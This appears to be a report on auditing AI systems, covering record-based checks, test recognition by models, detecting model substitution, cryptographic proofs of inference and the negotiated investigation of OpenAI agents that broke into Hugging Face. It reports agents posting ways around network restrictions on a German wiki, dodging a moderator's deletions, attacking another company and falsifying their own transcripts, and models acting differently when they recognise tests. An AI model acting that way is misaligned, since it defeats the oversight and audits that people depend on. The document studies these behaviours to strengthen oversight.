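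For its 2016 analysis of COMPAS, the sentencing tool in the Loomis case, ProPublica used a records request to obtain risk scores for more than 18,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. Its journalists searched court records by name and date of birth, and compared the scores of about 7,200 people with any new charges over two years. Among black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had received a low score.

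Northpointe, the developer, objected that a given score meant much the same for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend. Both sides had the arithmetic right. Researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general equalise both the error rates and the share of high scorers who reoffend. The records could show how errors were distributed between the groups, but not which measure of fairness a court should prefer.

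ProPublica also published its data, which let others check its analysis. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that the journalists had kept too many reoffenders in the two-year sample, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake had little effect on the gap in false alarms.

In a 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers compared Epic's reported accuracy for its sepsis model with their own measurement. The model warns hospital staff which patients may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers measured 0.63. At an alert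 threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

Epic disputed the result, saying that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. In 2022 it released a revised version that defines the onset of sepsis differently, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the current product. Local training also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another.

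Records can mislead when the system's decisions determine which outcomes people later learn about. If a benefits agency investigates only the claims that the model flags, its records will omit any fraud in the others, and the model will appear to miss nothing. The agency can correct this by investigating a small random sample of unflagged claims.

### Agent messages on an abandoned German wiki

Some AI systems now act on the open internet, where they can leave evidence on other people's machines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several outside researchers began to look for other incidents. On 4 September, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki that had received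 20 edits in the previous decade. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited the same research in a letter to OpenAI and put the number at "nearly 20,000".

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how researchers first worked out where the agents could have left traces. An agent that is allowed to read the web but not write to it could still leave messages on a site whose software accepts edits through ordinary page requests. The researchers asked another company's model, Kimi K3, to list types of software with this weakness, which included early wikis, and then used a script to probe each type. They reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history and published the agents' posts with personal details removed.

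The posts indicate that the agents had a timed task that involved looking up facts on the web. The first successful edit to DSEwiki was on 24 May. From 16 June, agents posted answers for others to copy and ways around their network restrictions. One agent noted that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ. Activity almost stopped on 22 June, a day after the first visit from an internet address linked to OpenAI.

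Nobody outside OpenAI could be sure whose agents were editing the wiki, since anyone can type a company's name. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that about 98.5% of the agents' edits came from addresses at Microsoft's cloud service, but many other customers rent machines there. Together, the names, addresses and timing were strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI later confirmed it, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

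Other sites have had no such confirmation. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 of them but could not link most of these to any company. Caution is sensible because humans can also write posts that appear to come from agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined a social network for AI agents that had attracted attention for posts about machine consciousness and hostility to humanity. The agents' software activated them at regular intervals, so Li measured how irregular the gaps between posts were and concluded that humans had driven most of the viral stories.

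The German case reveals more about OpenAI's internal systems than ordinary outside testing could, since the agents were probably running inside the company. OpenAI and the evaluation group METR had published reports on the Hugging Face attack nine days earlier, but neither explicitly mentioned the wiki. METR (2026) had worked under terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information. Von Arx and colleagues needed no such terms, but they couldn't see the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI holds, or tell whether the task was part of training or testing. They could also find only what the agents had written in public, so they might have found nothing if the agents had used a private channel.

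### Models that recognise tests

Even with unlimited queries, outsiders cannot inspect the weights, query a model that the vendor uses only internally, or read the logs of other people's conversations. A model may also respond differently when an input looks like a test. This need not involve consciousness, because test questions tend to be unusually tidy or specific, and training can link such features to different behaviour.

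In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model several questions about every record, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC, here the chance that a random test scores higher than a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each closed model family, the newest release did best. Needham and colleagues (2025) had reported AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which models act as agents.

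These figures show what models can do when asked directly, not how often they distinguish tests from real use unprompted or whether they then change their behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of unprompted recognition that Anthropic made inside its own models. Signs that the model recognised a test appeared in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

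Reading a model's answers is not a reliable way to detect whether it distinguishes tests from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. In all six, a simple measurement of internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign that the model had identified it as a test. The test prompts and the real ones differed in subject and style, so the measurement may partly reflect those differences.

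Evidence conflicts on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that OpenAI and Apollo Research found more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that stating they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. The effect may well vary between models and kinds of behaviour, so a tester cannot assume that it is absent. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

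Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a safety claim allows up to 10% in real use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, so the model exceeds the limit even though it appeared to pass. Averaging over more tests cannot reveal the gap, because they all measure only the test rate. The tester needs a separate estimate of the real rate, taken from conditions close to real use.

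Outsiders have some advantage in testing a system without it recognizing the test. Old claims sent through the agency's normal account look like ordinary work because they once were, and donated conversations and past decisions come from real use. Methods that use real cases are therefore the least exposed to this problem, but they cover only situations that have already arisen. Finding out whether a model would help with an attack before one happens requires invented cases.

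### Legal risks for testers

In the United States, the main criminal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service was enough to violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. It held that the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse access they have.

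A tester with a valid account who only asks forbidden questions is therefore probably not committing this crime. But the court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password. A tester who opens a new account after a ban has a weaker legal position, and it is unclear how the ruling applies to someone who tricks a model into ignoring its filters. *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 case, gives some support for using test accounts. Researchers wanted to create false profiles to study discrimination on job sites, and a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., found that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the Act.

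Since 2022, the Justice Department has also had a policy of not charging people under the Act for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reports. The policy does not bind companies or state prosecutors, and a study of bias in benefit decisions may not count as security research.

Companies can still sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn brought such a claim against hiQ, a firm that copied data from public profiles. An appeals court thought hiQ had probably not broken the computer-access law, but in 2022 a trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

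The more common risk is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. Reid Southen, a film artist and co-author, lost access to the image generator Midjourney while he was testing whether it reproduced scenes from films. A ban does the vendor almost no harm, but it can end a 30,000-query test halfway through, and researchers who fear one may choose safer topics.

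### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researchers followed published rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or non-profits decide which researchers qualify, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

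Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which protects testers only if the system's owner has adopted it. OpenAI invites good-faith reports of security flaws and pays for some of them, but such an invitation doesn't clearly cover research into discrimination or bad advice.

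Recent US state laws and bills on the most capable AI models place duties on large developers. They create no new offence for researchers, but they give researchers no safe harbour either. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks.

The design of a safe harbour also affects the tests. If researchers have to register their accounts in advance, the vendor knows which questions are test questions. If they instead appeal after a suspension, they stay anonymous for longer, but the suspension interrupts the test. Having a university keep the list of approved accounts would avoid both problems, provided the vendor agreed to restore an account at the university's request without learning what the researcher was testing.

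## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named or tested. It can make an accurate audit finding irrelevant to the system the public uses. The model name that accompanies each answer can't rule out substitution, because the vendor supplies that name too.

### Products that behave differently under inspection

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because the engine software detected laboratory conditions, from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University reported a discrepancy in 2014 after driving cars with measuring equipment on board, which did not require the source code. Volkswagen admitted the deception to US regulators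 in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

Uber changed what its app showed depending on who was using it. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the company had identified city officials investigating its drivers and shown them a version of the app full of cars that did not exist.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous AI answers, did not guarantee that a ranked model matched the public one. Llama 4 Maverick reached second place as an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. The leaderboard's organisers said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4. Developers could withhold the scores of weaker variants. If 27 variants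 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Several members of the research team work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta.

A vendor could automate such a switch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how a provider could compare each incoming prompt with known test questions, send any match to the genuine model, and answer all other prompts with a cheaper one. The provider could also use the cheaper model for a random share of requests and reduce that share when the queries look like an audit. The substitute could be a quantised version of the genuine model, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Cai and colleagues devised these strategies to test auditing methods, and did not catch a company using them.

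### Comparing the outputs of two endpoints

An auditor who suspects that a company has swapped the audited model for another can compare answers from the company's endpoint (the address at which it serves the model) with answers from a reference endpoint. Ideally, the reference is a copy of the audited model's weights that the auditor runs itself. The auditor sends each prompt to both many times because a language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.

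The most common measure of the distance between the two sets of answers is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It is the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average similarity between two suspect answers, minus twice the average similarity between one answer from each. In symbols:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent answers from the reference P, y and y′ are independent answers from the suspect Q, k measures similarity, and E is the average. If both endpoints serve the same model with the same settings, the terms cancel.

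Suppose the reference fraud model recommends "refer" for a borderline claim 70% of the time, and the suspect model does so 50% of the time. Let k be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The probability of agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for two reference answers, 0.5 for two suspect answers, and 0.5 for one answer from each model. The squared distance is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

Small samples from identical models will also differ a little. To allow for this, the auditor pools all the answers, then randomly splits them into two groups and recalculates the distance perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

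Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared longer answers in *Model Equality Testing* by counting the positions at which two answers had the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that were quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text is recognisable later). In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints from nine companies serving Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Eleven gave answers that did not match those from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

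Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses. A failed test does not identify the cause. The company may have quantised the weights or merely implemented a setting incorrectly.

Cai and colleagues found that a dishonest provider could defeat this test fairly easily. When a quantised copy supplied 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Asking the model for its name worked no better, because a system prompt could make it answer "Llama". Checking for identical answers also failed, because across 100 queries the answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model, even with randomness switched off.

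*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is much better at finding occasional substitution. An honest change of settings tends to shift all of a model's answers together, whereas an occasional substitute adds a few answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how improbable each answer is compared with a typical one. After adjusting for the overall level of randomness, the auditor counts the answers whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above the model's expected level. The endpoint fails if it has more of these answers than any of the honest configurations would normally produce.

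In tests on 26 endpoints that its developers classed as honest, the method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, an audit of 200 requests detected a substitute that answered 10% of them at least 69% of the time. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. But in one setting, where the substitute was the model developer's previous release running on the developer's own platform, the detection rate was zero, and it rose to only 7% when the old release answered a quarter of requests. This gap matters because an older release is among the most likely substitutes.

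Hidden system prompts cause the opposite error, making a test report a different model when the model is unchanged. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to unchanged models in *AgentProv*, Gao and colleagues' test made this error in 67% of cases, and a newer test of text outputs did so in 53%. Wang and colleagues instead offer a model several equivalent tools, such as calendar programs from different companies, and record which one it picks. This method gave a false alarm in 7% of cases and distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. Its low sensitivity to system prompts is also a drawback for a regulator, because it could miss a new prompt that changes who receives benefits.

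### Testing without a copy of the weights

Anyone can download Llama and use it as a reference, but the vendor of a closed model keeps the weights. Wang and colleagues suggest using the vendor's official API as the reference, which is a good way to check resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and found signs of false claims about models at some of the endpoints it audited. Wang and colleagues cite a 45.8% failure rate across 24 such endpoints, including cases where GLM-4-9B, a small open model, was substituted for GPT-5. But the official API can't be used to check the vendor that runs it.

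The auditor of a closed model can save some outputs during the audit and compare later outputs with them. This comparison detects changes but cannot establish that either set of outputs came from a particular file of weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists retraining, quantisation and new system prompts among the possible causes of such changes.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. When the researchers asked some providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. An auditor who detects a change therefore still depends on the provider to explain it.

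The comparison can also miss a substitution. If the vendor gave the auditor a special model on the first day and still serves it to that account, nothing will appear to have changed. The regulator should therefore send old claims through both its own account and the benefits agency's. If the answers differ by more than chance, the audit may not have covered the system the agency uses. If they match, both accounts probably use the same model, unless the vendor recognised the test claims on both.

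### Committing to the weights and checking samples

Cryptography can link an answer to a particular file of model weights. At the time of the audit, the vendor publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to that file. Gambling regulators already check the software in gaming machines in a similar way. But a language model's hash alone does not show which file produced an answer on the vendor's servers.

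The simplest check is to repeat a sample of the work. Someone whom the vendor trusts with the weights checks their hash, then uses them to re-run logged claims with the original settings and random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. As *DiFR* (2025) notes, the statistical identity tests do not use a shared seed. They can only assess a batch of answers, whereas a re-run can check a single one. The re-run may still differ slightly from the original because different chips and software round numbers differently.

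*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check samples of the provider's computation without receiving the model's weights. The provider divides the computation into blocks and gives the customer hashes of the numbers that pass between them. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the hashes. A secure enclave, a part of the processor isolated from the machine's operator, then recomputes those blocks and reports whether the results match.

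If the provider has falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten at random, the customer has about a 65% chance of finding at least one false block (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only one block is false, the chance is 1%. The provider has to commit to all the blocks before the customer chooses which to check, so it can't steer the check away from false ones.

AFTUNE also covers fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model. In the benefits case, the vendor might retrain the audited model on recent claims, which would change the hash. The training records would let a regulator confirm that the vendor produced the new weights by training the audited ones on the agreed data with the agreed settings. The regulator would still need a new test to establish whether the new model is as fair as the old one.

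Recording this evidence added 11% to 36% to the training time of language models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Checking answers was harder because, with bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, legitimate rounding differences were large enough to hide cheating. Reliable checks needed the more precise float32. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead uses cryptography to prove facts about training. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations the method covers took about 131 seconds for a 512-token check, plus roughly half an hour to commit to the weights.

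### Proving that an answer came from the audited weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here, the statement is that the weights in the published commitment produce a given output from a given input. The vendor expresses the model's arithmetic as a large set of equations and commits to the intermediate values. It must then combine the equations using random numbers that it could not predict when it made the commitment. A false value anywhere would almost certainly make the combined equation fail, so the regulator can check the proof without repeating the whole computation.

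Until recently, cryptographic proofs of inference took too long to be practical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper proposes a lighter check that reveals only some of the model's internal values. The provider can commit to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but each check covers only a sample of it.

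Complete proofs now work for much larger models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that hides the weights. It can handle Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre chip. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

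Solberg's own system, Sable, took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a benefits agency could get proofs for a million claims of that length a year for about $64,000, using three graphics processors almost continuously. That is modest for decisions about people's income, though the same overhead would be prohibitive for a popular chatbot. But Sable does not hide the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable therefore suits open models, or a regulator that asks for proofs of a small random sample.

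The two systems also differ in how much they prove. Solberg reports that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next, and that it does not check random sampling. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stops.

Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding varies between machines. This slightly changes the model. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version disagrees with its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The auditor has to test the whole-number version, and the vendor has to use it for real claims.

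These proofs let the regulator check which model the vendor ran without trusting the vendor's account, but the vendor still has to produce them. The regulator should demand proofs for the answers given during the audit as well as for later ones. Otherwise the vendor could publish the hash of one model and show the auditor a different model.

### When the weights match but the system has changed

Suppose the vendor's fraud model passes an audit in March, when it wrongly refers 2% of honest claims for investigation. The vendor publishes the hash of the weights. In June the vendor adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to treat any gap in a claimant's address history as a warning sign. One honest claimant in ten has such a gap, and the model now refers 20% of them. The overall rate of wrongful referrals rises to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, almost double the audited figure. The hash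 still matches and every proof is valid, because the audited weights produced those answers.

A filter applied after the model answers can have the same effect. If a new rule changes "pay" to "refer" for all large claims, the proof will correctly show that the model answered "pay". The agency will find the discrepancy only if it compares the proven answer with the one it received.

The vendor might also route short claims to a cheaper model. The vendor could not produce valid proofs for those answers under the audited hash, but it could offer proofs only for the long claims. The regulator therefore needs the right to choose which answers the vendor must provide proofs for.

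A better commitment would cover the system prompt, filters, routing rules and settings as well as the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system meant to prove which hidden prompt and numerical precision a provider used, without revealing the prompt or changing the provider's normal software. One proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet finished showing that this version keeps the provider's secrets. For filters and routing, which are ordinary programs, remote attestation (a signed statement from secure hardware about the code it has loaded) may be more practical.

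The regulator could also detect the June change by repeating the March test through the agency's account. It would expect about 114 wrongful referrals among 3,000 honest claims, instead of 60. The increase would show that the March finding no longer described the system in use, but it would not identify the new line in the prompt.

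## Access arranged with the developer

A regulator that detects a change in a model's decisions will want to know the cause, but most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. Unless a law or contract already guarantees access, the regulator has to negotiate for it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what a developer granted and refused in a negotiation over access. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

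Arrangements of this kind are usually called structured access. Toby Shevlane proposed structured access in a 2022 paper as a way to release AI models safely. Developers at the time tended either to publish a model's weights or to keep the model to themselves. Shevlane suggested that they keep the model on their own servers and let people use it remotely, with limits on what users could do and safeguards against copying or modifying it. In an audit, structured access means controlled access that lets auditors run agreed tests without being given the model. Shevlane wanted developers to have this control so that they could prevent misuse by customers, but it is less welcome when the developer is being audited.

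### What each level of access adds

The main levels of access, from shallowest to deepest, are the public API, the API without safety filters, reasoning traces and logs, fine-tuning, the model's internals, checkpoints from training, and interviews with staff. In a 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues argued for access beyond the public API, which gives an auditor only what a customer gets.

With the safety filters off, an auditor can test the model separately from the programs around it. Suppose the benefits vendor's filter deletes any mention of nationality from the model's explanations. Over the public API, the auditor would never see nationality given as a reason. Without the filter, the auditor might find it in one referral out of ten. Filters can also obstruct the audit. Wijk and colleagues were using an OpenAI model to analyse records of an attack, and OpenAI's filters against hacking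 caused problems until OpenAI gave them a version without those filters.

Reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, are the text that many models write before they answer. Vendors often show customers only a summary of them. Two models may refer the same claim for investigation, one because the income figures conflict and the other because the claimant moved house twice. Their final answers would look identical, but their traces could show the difference. A trace is not always an accurate account of what determined the answer, so the auditor should still test it, for example by removing one of the claimant's addresses and running the claim again. Logs add a record of what happened in real use.

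Evaluators with fine-tuning access can uncover abilities that a model has but does not display. If the model fails a set of hacking tasks, then passes most of them after training on a few dozen examples, it probably had much of the skill already. Such tests matter most when the weights are public, or when someone might steal them, because an attacker could do the same training. OpenAI ran such experiments on gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights in 2025. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI did the training and had the right, under a nondisclosure agreement, to approve METR's published review.

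Access to internals covers the weights and the numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer. It makes searching for failures much more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one word in a 50-word claim can change the model's answer from "pay" to "refer", and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words. There are about 50 × 100,000 = 5 million possible changes. Over an API, the auditor would have to send all of them to be sure. With access to internals, the auditor can calculate a gradient, which estimates how much each change would move the model's score. One gradient takes about as much computing as a few ordinary answers and ranks all 5 million changes, so the auditor can test just the few hundred most promising ones. The ranking is approximate, so this method can find failures but cannot prove that there are none.

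An auditor can compare checkpoints saved at different times to work out when a behaviour first appeared and which stage of training might have caused it. In July 2026, Apollo Research argued that outsiders should examine training runs as well as finished models, and the Hugging Face attack supports this view. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training". A test of the last checkpoint might have detected the communication but not its increase, which is the best clue to its cause. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so tests of released models would not have covered it.

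In interviews, staff can explain what the files leave out, such as which tests the company dropped and who overruled a safety concern. They can also tell an auditor which records exist, so the auditor knows what to request. But the company can easily influence the interviews by choosing who speaks.

These levels form only a rough order. An auditor may see internal documents or meet staff without testing the model. A shallow level is often enough. In the benefits case, the regulator would learn more about why wrongful referrals increased in June from the vendor's record of changes to the system prompt than from the weights.

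Brundage and colleagues instead define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much an auditor has to rely on the company's statements. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. AAL-2 calls for more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Under that rule, the benefits vendor's March audit would have expired when the vendor changed the prompt in June.

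### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI invited METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood. On 29 July 2026 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or concealed their actions, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test they were taking had contributed.

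OpenAI also chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model had gained administrator access to the system that agents later used as a message board, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. This period left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also left out the agents' posts on the German wiki, nearly all of which were made before 26 June.

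Regardless of date, the investigators were also not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were outside the scope too.

OpenAI initially planned a single two-day visit. It gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents at work, then about 200 more when they asked for broader data. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from the message board, but only late on the final day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back.

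On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

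For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it selected them by a simple rule, taking the test runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. The investigators repeated their check with 100 random messages, tracing 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author. In total they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate contain slightly over 90% of the board's activity that week. The fuller data changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

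Other auditors could use the same check. If the benefits vendor hands over what it calls a complete log, the regulator can pick 100 of the agency's decision letters at random and look for each claim in the log. If all 100 are there, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of claims missing. The regulator has an advantage over the investigators because the letters come from the agency, not the vendor. At OpenAI, the company supplied both the transcripts and the message board, so the check could establish that the two matched, but not that the copy of the board was complete.

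On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published an account of what such an investigation requires, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. Comparing that account with the agreement shows how much OpenAI withheld.

| What METR said investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
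| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly complete for the main week of the attack |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said that it had locked away the internal model after the incident and that even its own researchers could not use it. This is a sensible precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it also meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test the investigators' explanations by putting the model in a similar situation.

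The shortage of time affected the quality of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Checking a sample with another company's model would have reduced this risk, if OpenAI had allowed that model to see the transcripts.

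### Redactions and the pressure to keep good relations

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but had agreed to let the investigators describe the general scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

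OpenAI sent comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. The investigators accepted corrections and changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Changes of emphasis can matter as much as redactions, because most people read only the summary and cannot tell which sentences were toned down.

METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

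METR viewed the arrangement favourably overall. In its report, METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and thanked OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts, making staff available at a busy time and bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was under way. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

Fortune (2026) reports that commentators asked why the investigators had only six days, and why OpenAI had excluded the agents' earlier break-out and its aftermath. Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, is more hostile, objecting that OpenAI provided the premises, the data, the credits and the model that did the analysis, and that policymakers received nothing that would let them repeat the work.

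The strongest of these objections is that others cannot repeat the work, because readers have to trust the investigators' account of 1,300 transcripts they cannot see. The complaint about OpenAI's choice of data is fair for the first two visits, but the third set was selected by a rule that the investigators could check and did check. A company determined to hide the extent of the incident would hardly have invited them back with better data. Still, OpenAI decided whether to grant each extension, and if it had refused one, the investigators could have done little except publish a weaker report with a warning.

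### What unpublished evidence changed at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models and has given METR fuller versions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report. They tested no models and had much less access than the investigators at OpenAI, but examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

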